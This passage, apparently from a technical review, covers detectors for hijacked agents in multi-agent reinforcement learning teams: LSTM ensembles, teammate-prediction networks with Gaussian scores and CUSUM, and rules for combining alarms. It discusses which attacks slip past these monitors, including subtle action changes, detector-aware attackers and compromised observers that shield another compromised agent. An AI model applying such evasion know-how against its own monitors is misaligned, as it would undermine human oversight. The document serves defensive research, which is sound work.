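How bad this is depends on what share of the test steps were attacked. If the test data came only from attacked episodes, that share was a quarter, and flagging every step would have given 25% precision and 100% recall. In that case, the ensemble's 28% precision and 85% recall in physical deception would be hardly any better, and it would have flagged well over half of the normal steps.

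The test data may have contained fewer attacked steps than the attack rates imply. Lischke and colleagues say only that they tested on "undistributed data", apparently meaning data without the even split used in training. If the attacker had replaced every action in the tests with a 100% attack rate, there would have been no normal steps to flag by mistake, and precision would have been 100%. It was 100% in only two of the six settings and between 77% and 91% in the others. The tests probably included some attack-free episodes, or perhaps counted a step as normal when the attacker happened to choose the action the agent would have taken anyway. If there were attack-free episodes, fewer than a quarter of the steps would have been attacked at the lowest rate, and a precision of 28% would be better than it looks.

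Precision should rise as attacks become more common, even if the detector is no better at recognising them. Lischke and colleagues report a gradual increase, but their table shows one only in navigation and black-box physical deception. In white-box physical deception, precision jumped from 28% to 92% between attack rates of 25% and 50%, then fell to 84% at 100%. Doubling the share of attacked steps would have raised precision to only about 56% if the detector had flagged normal steps just as often. Either it made far fewer mistakes on normal steps at the 50% rate, or the two tests differed in some other way. The paper gives no test-set sizes or margins of error, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

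Lischke and colleagues blame the low precision on the even split in the training data. This plausibly explains the classifier's false alarms, because a network trained on as many attacked steps as normal ones will tend to classify doubtful steps as attacks. It explains the predictors' false alarms less well, because the predictors use a fixed threshold of 0.10 and flag a healthy agent whenever they assign its action a low probability, however common attacks were in training.

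The design sends the classifier's alarms, but not the predictors', to a human who is supposed to filter out the false ones. Lischke and colleagues don't describe how this would work. The reviewer would have to judge single time steps, perhaps while the team is still operating. The paper's introduction also states that the disturbances compromised agents cause are often invisible to humans, which makes a human check less reassuring.

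### What each part contributes

In StarCraft, the ensemble's average recall across all attack rates was about 7% higher than the baselines'. The paper does not specify whether this means percentage points. The advantage was smaller in the particle tasks. Lischke and colleagues attribute the gap to the complexity of StarCraft, where each step contains many numbers and simple classifiers perform poorly. The extra history that the LSTMs received could also explain part of the gap.

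The paper reports no precision for the baselines, so it shows that the ensemble caught more attacks but not that it was a better detector overall. The ensemble may have caught more simply by raising more alarms. The design makes this likely, because the predictors can add alarms to the classifier's but can't cancel any.

The paper has no ablation study, in which researchers remove one part of a system at a time and repeat the test to see what each part contributes. The closest substitute is the comparison with the binary LSTM baseline, which resembles the ensemble without its predictors. If that baseline is the same network as the ensemble's classifier, the ensemble could not have had lower recall, however poor its predictors were, and even random extra alarms would have raised recall. A fairer test would compare the classifier alone, the predictors alone and the full ensemble, with thresholds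 set so that all three flag the same share of normal steps.

It is also unclear how well the detector would handle unfamiliar attacks. Lischke and colleagues trained and tested it on the same family of attacks, and none of the attackers knew about the detector. The predictors are the part most likely to generalise, but the table doesn't include separate results for them, so its figures could come almost entirely from a classifier that learned to recognise these particular attacks.

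### Finding the agent responsible

The detector flags a step if any agent's action is too improbable, so a correct alarm may be triggered by a healthy agent instead of the compromised one. With the probabilities from the worked example, two healthy teammates acting independently would trigger an alarm on $1 - 0.83^2$, or 31%, of attacked steps, even if the predictor for the compromised agent never flagged an action. A score based only on whether the step was attacked would count all of these alarms as successful detections.

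The attack may also make healthy agents behave oddly. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues studied this problem at the laboratory where most of the work on the LSTM ensemble took place. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), they point out that the 2022 detector finds anomalous time steps but does not identify where the failure began.

Their own detector measures how sharply each agent's policy reacts to small changes in its observation, and flags the agent when the reaction goes well beyond its normal range. They tested it on navigation teams of three and five agents and on a StarCraft team of three. The first agent it flagged was the compromised one in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, depending on the task and the training algorithm. In one episode with five agents, the attacker controlled agent 3 from step 5 to step 8, but the detector first flagged an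 agent at step 7, and it was agent 1, which was healthy. A small deviation by agent 3 had grown into a large disturbance in agent 1, which was more sensitive.

To correct such mistakes, Shefin and colleagues used the critic networks to estimate how strongly each agent's action affected the others, then followed the strongest amplifying influence back from the flagged agent to its source. This identified the right agent in 40% to 71% of the cases where a healthy agent had triggered the first alarm. It did worst in the five-agent navigation team trained with MADDPG, where influence was spread thinly across the agents. The method needs access to the agents' policies and critics, and it assumes that each failure starts with a single agent.

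## Detectors that predict what each teammate will do next

Kiarash Kazari, Ezzeldin Shereen and György Dán at KTH Royal Institute of Technology avoided the central link that the LSTM ensemble needs by having the agents watch each other. Each agent runs one recurrent neural network per teammate, trained only on normal play, to predict that teammate's next action. In 2023, Kazari and colleagues published a version for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and in 2025 they published one for continuous actions.

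Each agent uses a separate network for every teammate it watches, so a team of five needs 20 networks and a team of ten needs 90. The 2023 detector uses gated recurrent units, a simpler variant of the LSTM.

### A score for actions from a short list

Where the LSTM ensemble uses a fixed minimum, the 2023 detector compares the probability of an action with that of the most likely one. The score for one step is

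$$z_t = \ln\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)},$$

where $p_t(a_t)$ is the predicted probability of the action the teammate took. The normality score is the average over the last $w$ steps:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} z_l.$$

Before $w$ steps of an episode have passed, it averages over all the steps so far. The watching agent raises an alarm when $c_t$ falls below a threshold.

With the predictions from the earlier worked example, the five actions score as follows:

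| Action | Predicted probability | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 0 |
| Up | 0.21 | −1.08 |
| Nothing | 0.09 | −1.93 |
| Right | 0.05 | −2.52 |
| Down | 0.03 | −3.03 |

If the agent does nothing, the score is $\ln(0.09/0.62)$, or −1.93. Dividing by the highest probability accounts for the network's confidence. With a dozen possible actions, the most likely one might have a probability of only 0.12, and an action with probability 0.09 would then score −0.29, though the ensemble's rule would treat both cases the same way.

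If the predictions are calibrated, a healthy agent averages −0.62 per step in this situation, while an attacker who picks among the five actions at random averages −1.71. A threshold of −1.2 lies between the two. It would be useless for single steps, because a healthy agent scores below it 17% of the time, but averaging over a longer window makes the two easier to tell apart.

Averaging still misses patterns such as repetition, because the score only adds up how improbable each action was. The agent from the earlier example that goes up ten times in a row averages −1.08 here, and a healthy agent's ten-step average would fall that low about 6% of the time.

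The normal level of the score also changes with the situation. It is −0.62 in the example, but 0 when all the actions are equally likely and about −0.18 when the network gives one action a 96% probability and the other four 1% each. A single threshold is therefore stricter in some situations than in others. Kazari and colleagues point out that standard tests such as Pearson's chi-square don't solve this, because they compare data with one fixed distribution and the predicted distribution changes at every step.

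### Results with discrete actions

Kazari and colleagues tested the 2023 detector against two attackers who did not take it into account. One controlled an agent's actions and had learned to minimise the team's reward. The other falsified the agent's observations, using the method Lin and colleagues had tried on a StarCraft unit. The table gives the AUC from 400 episodes per attack, with the score averaged over the episode so far.

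| Task | Team | Controlled actions | Falsified observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, Stalkers and Zealots | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, mixed infantry with a medical ship | 10 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag | 3 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-based foraging | 5 | 0.979 | 0.873 |

Detection is easiest in StarCraft because each unit has more than ten possible actions, and at any given moment the network gives some of them almost no probability. An attacker who doesn't try to evade the detector will soon pick one of those. Tag has only five actions, and the network gives them all about the same probability in the first few steps, so the score stays near 0 during those steps with or without an attack.

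Falsified observations were slightly harder to detect in every task, which fits the later results of Chen and colleagues.

In most of these tests, the attack began at the first step, which suits a score averaged over the whole episode. Kazari and colleagues also tested attacks that began at a random point in the first half. This change made little difference in Tag but a considerable difference in the ten-unit StarCraft battle, where normal steps before the attack can hide a later drop in the score.

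### Predicting a range of movements

The network cannot assign a probability to every continuous action because there are infinitely many. One solution is to divide the range of each number in an action into intervals and treat each combination of intervals as one action. An agent's action in Tag consists of five numbers, so three intervals per number give $3^5 = 243$ combinations. In World Comm, a particle task in which four agents chase a rival that can hide in forests, one chaser is a leader whose actions consist of nine numbers, which gives $3^9 = 19{,}683$ combinations.

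The 2025 detector instead predicts a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which extends the bell curve to several numbers at once. The network outputs a mean $\mu$, which is the predicted action, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes the spread around it. This takes 20 outputs for an agent in Tag and 54 for the leader in World Comm.

The network produces $\Sigma$ indirectly. It outputs a triangular matrix $L$, and the detector computes $\Sigma = LL^\top$, which guarantees a valid covariance matrix as long as $L$ has no zeros on its diagonal. Training then minimises the average of

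$$2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\ln l_k + y^\top y, \qquad y = L^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

over the recorded actions of healthy teammates. Here $d$ is the number of values in an action, $a$ is the action taken and $l_k$ are the diagonal entries of $L$. The first term penalises the network for predicting a wide spread, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to that spread. A network that always hedged would do badly on the first term, and an overconfident one would do badly on the second.

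The score has the same form as before, with probability densities in place of probabilities. A Gaussian density is highest at its mean, so the score simplifies to

$$z_t = \ln\frac{f_t(a_t)}{f_t(\mu_t)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a_t-\mu_t)^\top\Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t) = -\tfrac{1}{2}D_t^2,$$

where $D_t$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the action and the prediction. (The paper writes $-D/2$ and calls $D$ the Mahalanobis distance, but its $D$ is the square of that distance.)

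### Why a healthy agent averages −d/2

This score has a fixed normal level, which the 2023 score lacks. The vector $y$ expresses the agent's deviation from the prediction in units of the predicted spread. If the prediction is right, the $d$ entries of $y$ are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The squared distance is the sum of their squares:

$$D^2 = y_1^2 + y_2^2 + \dots + y_d^2.$$

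The square of a standard Gaussian variable has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so $D^2$ has a mean of $d$ and a variance of $2d$. Multiplying by $-\tfrac12$ changes the mean to $-d/2$ and divides the variance by 4, giving $d/2$. Neither depends on the situation, because an agent that is hard to predict gets a wide distribution, which cancels out its larger deviations.

Kazari and colleagues compared the predicted mean with the average score of healthy agents:

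| | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values per action | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Predicted mean | −2 | −2.5 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
| Measured average | −2.010 | −2.490 | −4.441 | −0.508 |

The close match, which they take as evidence that the Gaussian assumption is reasonable, is weaker evidence than it looks. The mean of $-d/2$ follows from the covariance alone, so a network that gets the mean and spread right will match it whatever the distribution's shape. Training also pushes the average towards this value, because a network that predicts too narrow or too wide a spread overall can reduce its loss by rescaling it. Only the variance of $d/2$ depends on the Gaussian shape, and the comparison doesn't cover it.

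The argument for a Gaussian also fits some of the teams better than others. Kazari and colleagues note that many learning algorithms represent a policy as a Gaussian. This is true of PPO, which trained the teams in Multiwalker and Pistonball. The teams in Tag and World Comm learned with a form of DDPG, whose policies always choose the same action in the same situation. For these teams, the spread in a teammate's predictions comes from what the teammate cannot observe, and it could have any shape.

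### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Because the normal level is fixed, detecting an attack becomes the standard statistical problem of noticing as early as possible that the mean of a series has changed. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) surveys the methods. The simplest, the Shewhart chart, compares each new observation with a limit and ignores earlier ones, much as the LSTM ensemble does with its predicted probabilities. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up evidence over time.

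CUSUM keeps a running total that tends to fall while everything is normal and rise after a change. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total can't drop below zero, because otherwise a long normal period could push it so low that a later attack would take longer to detect.

In an example by Xie and colleagues, the mean of a noisy series rises at step 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is far too little to see in a plot. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 steps later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at step 112.

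The 2025 detector uses a two-sided CUSUM, which has one total for scores that are too low and another for scores that are too high. In the standard form, with $m = -d/2$ as the normal mean,

$$S^-_t = \max\big(0,\ S^-_{t-1} + (m - z_t) - k\big),$$

$$S^+_t = \max\big(0,\ S^+_{t-1} + (z_t - m) - k\big).$$

The allowance $k$ is the deviation that the test tolerates at each step. Some versions first divide the deviation by its standard deviation, so $k$ is in units of standard deviations, but the test otherwise works the same way.

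Take a walker with $d = 4$, so the normal mean is −2 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Let $k$ be 0.5. Suppose the numbers in the walker's action are uncorrelated and differ from the predicted ones by 2, 0, −2 and 2 standard deviations. Then

$$z_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}(4+0+4+4) = -6.$$

If the lower total was 0.3 before this step, it rises to $0.3 + (-2+6) - 0.5 = 3.8$. The upper total stays at 0. A second such action would raise the lower total to 7.3, while a step with an ordinary score of −2 would reduce it to 3.3.

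A single score of −6 is weak evidence of an attack. If the Gaussian prediction is right, a healthy walker scores −6 or lower on 1.7% of steps, or three or four times in a 200-step episode. Smaller deviations can add up if they persist. An attack that lowers the average score from −2 to −3 adds about 0.5 per step to the running total, so it would reach a threshold of 10 after about 20 steps. An attack that lowers the average only to −2.4 stays within the allowance, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

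The upper total rises when an agent is too predictable. A healthy walker's actions vary around the predicted action, so a walker that matches the prediction exactly at every step scores 0 each time and adds 1.5 to the upper total. The 2023 detector would never flag such an agent, because 0 is that detector's best possible score.

Xie and colleagues report that a slightly modified CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case detection delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Neither assumption holds here, because a network that misjudges one situation will probably misjudge the next one too, and a defender doesn't know in advance how an attack will change the score.

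Operators therefore have to choose the allowance $k$ by trial and error, and the choice affects how well the detector works. In Multiwalker, the AUC against an attacker who minimises the team's reward was 0.79 with no allowance, 0.99 with an allowance of 0.5 and 0.98 with an allowance of 1. Against random actions, it was 0.85, 0.99 and 0.55 at the same three settings. An operator who set the allowance to 1 after testing only the first attack would have detected the second barely better than chance. The main results use 0.5, so they show the detector with a well-chosen setting.

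### Results with continuous actions

Kazari and colleagues ran 500 episodes for each attack. Besides the reward-minimising attacker, they tested one that made the agent act at random and one that shifted each number in the agent's action slightly, in whichever direction lowered the agent's estimate of future reward.

For comparison, they adapted the 2023 detector by dividing each number's range into intervals. The table below also shows how much reward the team lost under each attack, calculated from the paper's average rewards. Each task uses a different reward scale.

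| Task | Attack | Reward lost | AUC, Gaussian | AUC, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Minimising reward | 94.9 | 0.996 | 0.972 |
| | Random actions | 62.9 | 0.995 | 0.855 |
| | Slight changes | 30.0 | 0.674 | 0.566 |
| Tag | Minimising reward | 36.9 | 0.993 | 0.948 |
| | Random actions | 33.7 | 0.843 | 0.893 |
| | Slight changes | 11.4 | 0.653 | 0.858 |
| World Comm | Minimising reward | 10.9 | 0.995 | 0.821 |
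| | Random actions | 7.2 | 0.677 | 0.713 |
| | Slight changes | 2.9 | 0.884 | 0.913 |
| Pistonball | Minimising reward | 145.5 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| | Random actions | 26.5 | 0.997 | 0.970 |
| | Slight changes | 13.5 | 0.581 | 0.554 |

The Gaussian detector caught the most harmful attack almost perfectly in all four tasks. Its results against the other two attacks varied by task. Random actions were easy to detect in Multiwalker and Pistonball but hard to detect in World Comm, and slight changes were hard to detect in every task except World Comm.

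The older method did better in four of the twelve comparisons, all in the two particle tasks. Kazari and colleagues suggest that it detected slight changes better because a small shift can push an action across the border between two intervals, which makes it look like a different action. In the Gaussian model, the same shift barely lowers the score. This doesn't explain why the older method was also better at detecting random actions in those tasks.

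### What the Gaussian and CUSUM each contribute

The newer detector in the table uses Gaussian predictions and replaces the older one's windowed averaging of scores with CUSUM. Kazari and colleagues also tested Gaussian predictions with windowed averaging, so the effects of the two changes can be separated.

| Detector | Multiwalker | Tag | World Comm | Pistonball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimising reward** | | | | |
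| Intervals, averaged | 0.972 | 0.948 | 0.821 | 0.758 |
| Gaussian, averaged | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian, CUSUM | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| **Random actions** | | | | |
| Intervals, averaged | 0.855 | 0.893 | 0.713 | 0.970 |
| Gaussian, averaged | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Gaussian, CUSUM | 0.995 | 0.843 | 0.677 | 0.997 |

Most of the improvement against the reward-minimising attack came from the Gaussian predictions. Against random actions, those predictions did worse than the intervals in every task when both detectors averaged their scores. Using CUSUM instead put the Gaussian predictions ahead of the intervals in Multiwalker and Pistonball, but not in the particle tasks. Against slight changes, CUSUM made little difference in most tasks and did marginally worse than averaging in two of them.

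The covariance matrix also helps the detector recognize random actions. With a simpler version that assumes the numbers in an action vary independently, AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker, from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag and from 0.67 to 0.55 in World Comm.

A small example shows why. Suppose an action consists of two numbers that each have a standard deviation of 1 and normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. An attacker sets one of them to 1.5 above its mean and the other to 1.5 below. A detector that assumes independence computes $D^2 = 1.5^2 + 1.5^2 = 4.5$, for a score of −2.25, which is unremarkable. With the correlation included,

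$$D^2 = \frac{1.5^2 + 2(0.9)(1.5^2) + 1.5^2}{1 - 0.9^2} = 45,$$

and the score is −22.5. Random actions break such patterns constantly, even when each number on its own looks normal.

Kazari and colleagues also tried Beta and Dirichlet distributions and got AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54 against random actions. The low AUCs may be partly due to windowed averaging, which these versions needed because their scores have no fixed mean under normal behavior. With windowed averaging, the Gaussian version reached an AUC of only 0.55 in World Comm.

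### Watching observations instead of actions

An attacked agent changes what its teammates see, so a team might be able to detect the attack without predicting anyone's actions. Kazari and colleagues tested this with a single-agent method from Zhang and colleagues' *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). For each type of action, the method fits a Gaussian to the observations that normally lead to that action. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new observation to the nearest Gaussian.

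In the team version, each healthy agent checked its own observations. The AUC against the reward-minimising attack was 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag. Against random actions and slight changes it was 0.5, no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the method, which was designed to detect manipulated or unfamiliar observations. A healthy agent's observations are genuine, and a misbehaving teammate may only lead it into situations that also occur in normal play. Even a correct alarm would not identify the compromised agent.

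### Fewer networks and more than one victim

Training one network per watched agent, shared by all its teammates, reduces the number of networks a team of ten needs from as many as 90 to 10. Sharing hardly changed the results. Against random actions, the AUC fell from 0.843 to 0.817 in Tag and rose from 0.677 to 0.713 in World Comm, and the other six figures stayed within 0.002. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a shared network can benefit from learning from several agents' experience. Sharing only works if the agents' observations have the same size and a similar structure, which rules out some mixed teams.

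The detector also worked when two agents were compromised. Kazari and colleagues counted an attack as detected only when the team had flagged both. In Multiwalker, the AUC was 0.998 against reward-minimising attacks and 0.997 against random actions. In Pistonball, it was 0.997 and 0.983. The detector had already done best on these tasks and attacks with a single victim, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would detect two victims in a harder task.

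### Whether the alarm points to the right agent

Each network watches one teammate, so each alarm points to a particular teammate as the suspect. But Shefin and colleagues write that the 2023 detector does not identify the agent where a failure began. They are concerned that the chain reaction described earlier can make a healthy agent look like the source.

The KTH detectors could make this mistake. Their networks learn from normal play, and an attack can push healthy agents into situations that normal play never includes. The networks would then predict those agents' actions poorly, and the agents' scores could drop along with the attacker's.

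The published AUCs don't show how often this happens. Kazari and colleagues chose a victim in each task and had the other agents monitor it, and the thresholds in both papers apply to the victim's scores. The AUCs therefore appear to measure how well the team recognises an attack on a known suspect, with false positives counted only in episodes without an attack. In real use, a team would have to monitor every member at once, which creates more chances to raise false alarms and to accuse the wrong agent during an attack.

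### Harmful attacks that escape detection

Kazari and colleagues conclude that an attack can remain even partly undetected only if it has "very limited impact on the performance of the system". One of their two examples supports this. Detection of slight changes in Pistonball had an AUC of only 0.581, but those changes reduced the team's normal reward by just 6%.

Their other example is random actions in World Comm, where they call the loss of reward negligible. The team lost 7.2 of its 37.6 points, or 19%, which is about two thirds of the 10.9 points it lost under the strongest attack. The AUC was only 0.677.

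Other results contradict the claim too. In Multiwalker, the team lost 30 points to slight changes, nearly a third of the damage of the strongest attack, yet these changes were detected with an AUC of just 0.674. In Tag, random actions did 91% as much damage as the strongest attack. They were detected with an AUC of 0.843, far below the 0.993 for an attack that was barely more harmful.

More harmful attacks are not always easier to detect, either. In World Comm, random actions did more than twice as much damage as slight changes but were harder to detect. The results support the narrower claim that the detector reliably caught attackers who tried to do as much damage as possible and did not try to avoid detection.

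### When prediction should fail

The method depends on agents being able to predict a teammate's likely actions from their own observations. If the teammate responds to things the other agents cannot see, their networks can only predict a wide range of actions, and many harmful actions will fall within it. This may be part of the problem in World Comm. The predicted mean of −4.5 corresponds to nine values per action, so the victim was apparently the leader, which can see every agent at all times, while its teammates lose sight of agents that hide in the forests. Random actions could easily fall within the broad range the teammates expect from the leader, whereas the reward-minimising attacker presumably chose more extreme ones.

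The 2023 detector had trouble in level-based foraging, where an attacker who knew the detector did as much damage as the strongest attack and usually escaped detection. One possible reason, according to Kazari and colleagues, is that the observations are weakly related. Another is that some tasks require such precise coordination that a small change in one agent's behaviour can ruin the result. Better predictions would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second, because the harmful change may be no larger than normal variation. A team in that position needs policies that tolerate a bad member, which Kazari and Dán (2026) have since developed in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*.

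The Gaussian version also works poorly when a teammate might reasonably do one of two very different things. Suppose an agent normally moves either left, at about −1, or right, at about +1, with equal probability and a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value, and its teammates can't tell which it will choose. A single Gaussian fitted to this behaviour has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1. Standing still, which the agent never does when uncompromised, therefore gets a perfect score of 0, while its normal movements score about −0.5.

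That is exactly the predicted average for $d = 1$, so this agent would pass the paper's check of the Gaussian assumption. Checking the variance would reveal the problem, because it would be about 0.01 instead of 0.5. The upper CUSUM total could still catch an agent that stood still for many steps if the allowance was well below 0.5, but it would miss a few such steps at a decisive moment.

The 2023 detector can represent such a choice, because it can give "left" and "right" a high probability and "nothing" a low one. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge the problem for continuous actions and suggest that a centralised detector might work better there, though that would bring back the central link that their design avoids.

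## Combining several models into one alarm

A ten-agent team built on the KTH design can run up to 90 networks, each of which can raise an alarm. The operator needs a rule that combines their outputs into one decision.

Designers combine models in four main ways. They can train several copies of one model and measure how much the copies disagree. They can run different kinds of models in sequence, as in the LSTM ensemble, whose predictors check only the steps that its classifier has passed. They can have several observers vote on a suspected agent, or they can merge different kinds of evidence about an agent into one score.

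### The arithmetic of alarms and votes

Suppose $K$ detectors examine the same episode, and each raises an alarm with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^K$. If a single alarm is enough (an any-of rule), the team's alarm goes off with probability

$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

If every detector has to agree (an all-of rule), the probability is $p^K$. If at least $u$ of the $K$ detectors have to agree, it is

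$$P_{u} = \sum_{j=u}^{K}\binom{K}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{K-j},$$

where $\binom{K}{j}$ counts the ways of choosing which $j$ detectors raise the alarm. Using each detector's recall for $p$ gives the combined recall, and using its false positive rate gives the combined false positive rate.

Five detectors with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate each would perform as follows:

| Alarms needed | Recall | False positive rate |
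|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.05% |
| 5 (all-of) | 32.8% | 0.001% |

A majority vote beats a single detector on both measures. The any-of rule has the highest recall, but its false alarms add up quickly.

The KTH detectors use an any-of rule, meaning that an alarm from any one detector raises the team's alarm. If each of 90 detectors has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per episode, the team's chance of a false alarm is $1-0.999^{90}$, or about 8.6%. Reducing that to 1% would require each detector to raise only about one false alarm in 9,000 episodes. The KTH tests used 400 or 500 episodes per attack, far too few to confirm such a low rate.

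Voting would reduce false alarms if the observers' errors were independent. Each agent in a team of ten has nine observers. Requiring two of them to agree before flagging that agent would cut the team's false positive rate from 8.6% to about 0.04%.

A vote also limits the damage that a compromised observer can do. Under an any-of rule, an attacker who controls one agent can make it accuse a healthy teammate. Under an all-of rule, the same agent can protect another compromised agent by staying silent. Requiring at least two votes, but not all of them, prevents both. There seems to be no published test of voting among learned agents that watch each other, so these figures come only from calculation.

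A cascade follows the same rules. Suppose a classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and a predictor has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. If either can raise the alarm, as in the LSTM ensemble, the pair has 98% recall and a 14.5% false positive rate. If the predictor must confirm the classifier's alarms, recall falls to 72% and the false positive rate to 0.5%. Requiring confirmation also saves computing time, because the predictor runs only when the classifier raises an alarm.

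### When detectors make the same mistakes

In practice, detectors rarely err independently. The observers of one agent all see the same action, and their networks were trained on the same episodes, so many of them are likely to wrongly flag the same unusual move by a healthy agent.

Suppose that half of each detector's errors in the five-detector example have a shared cause. In 5% of healthy episodes, something sets off all five detectors. In the remaining episodes, each detector raises a false alarm independently with probability $(0.10-0.05)/0.95$, or 5.3%. Similarly, 10% of attacks escape all five detectors, and each detector independently misses 11.1% of the others. A single detector still has 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, but the combined figures change:

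| Alarms needed | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any-of) | 90.0% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 89.9% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 5.0% |
| 5 (all-of) | 49.9% | 5.0% |

The majority vote now produces six times as many false alarms as it did with independent errors. No voting rule can bring the false positive rate below 5% or raise recall above 90%, even with more detectors that share the same errors.

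Correlation between the detectors' false alarms lowers the team's false alarm rate under the any-of rule. If all 90 detectors in the ten-agent team always raised false alarms together, the rate would be 0.1% instead of 8.6%. But if the detectors always gave the same output, 90 of them would be no more useful than one.

Averaging scores runs into the same limit. If each of $K$ scores has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

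$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and adding more can never reduce it by more than 50%. The benefit of an ensemble therefore depends on how different its members' errors are. The KTH researchers found that one network shared by all of an agent's observers worked about as well as separate networks, so training separate ones may have added little variety.

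### Deep ensembles and disagreement

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a neural network, each trained from different random starting values. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed the method in 2017 as a simple way to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Some designers also train each copy on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random from the training data with repeats allowed.

If each of $B$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_b$ and a variance $\sigma_b^2$, the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

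$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sigma_b^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\mu_b-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{model uncertainty}},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first part is randomness that the networks expect in the outcome itself, and more training data would not remove it. The second part is the disagreement among the networks, which tends to be large where they had little data to learn from.

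Suppose five networks predict how far a teammate will move, each with a variance of 0.04. In a familiar situation, their means are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the model uncertainty, which is the variance of these means, is 0.004. In an unfamiliar situation, the means are 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6, and the model uncertainty rises to 0.24. A single network would give a variance of 0.04 both times.

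Disagreement among the networks can fail to reveal a hijacked agent. The networks predict a teammate's action before it happens, so their disagreement depends on the situation and not on what the teammate then does. If an agent did something absurd in a familiar situation, the networks would still fully agree. Disagreement could still help to interpret a prediction error. A large error suggests a problem with the agent if the networks mostly agree, but if they disagree strongly, it may only mean that the situation is new, as it often would be for healthy agents caught up in an attack.

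Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, compared disagreement with prediction error in single-agent tasks. "Out-of-distribution" means that conditions differ from those in training. Their detector, PEDM, has five networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. It draws 200 possible next states from each network and uses the smallest squared error among the 1,000 as its score. An alternative score measured the spread of the 1,000 samples, which reflects both noise and model uncertainty.

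The researchers changed the physics or the actions partway through each episode, by up to 100%. The AUCs were:

| Score | CartPole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Smallest prediction error | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

CartPole is a pole balanced on a cart, HalfCheetah is a running robot, and the other two are robot arms. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks were often confident in the same wrong prediction, which is the problem of shared errors again.

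Taking the smallest error as the score works like an all-of rule, because the score is high only if every sample misses the true outcome. This did better than taking the mean, median or largest error in every scenario the researchers tested. PEDM's detection was close to chance when they changed the physics or actions by only 1%, but those changes hardly affected the agent's reward.

A detector of this kind reacts to unexpected outcomes, so it can miss an agent that has entered unfamiliar states where the dynamics are still as expected. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) criticises PEDM for this and treats unfamiliar states and changed dynamics as separate problems.

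### Whether heavy models are needed

Later work has compared simpler detectors with PEDM. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that one-step prediction errors miss disturbances that are correlated over time, such as a smudge on a camera lens that distorts every image in a similar way. For each state variable, their detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics from a short window and passes them to a separate Isolation Forest. It then averages the scores from all the forests.

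Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, kept the forests but reduced the statistics to two. One is the mean of the last ten values of a variable. The other measures how similar the latest value $x_w$ is to the earlier ones in the window:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\right),$$

where $s$ and $\sigma$ are settings and $w$ is the length of the window. The mean responds to a lasting shift, and the similarity responds to a change in how the variable moves from step to step. Training took about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

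In 24 tests with time-correlated noise, DEEDEE beat PEDM 23 times and DEXTER 16 times. The paper's text reports that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 24, but its results table shows PEDM ahead in one Reacher test, 0.87 to 0.82. PEDM often scored barely above 0.5 on this noise, as Nasvytis and colleagues had predicted.

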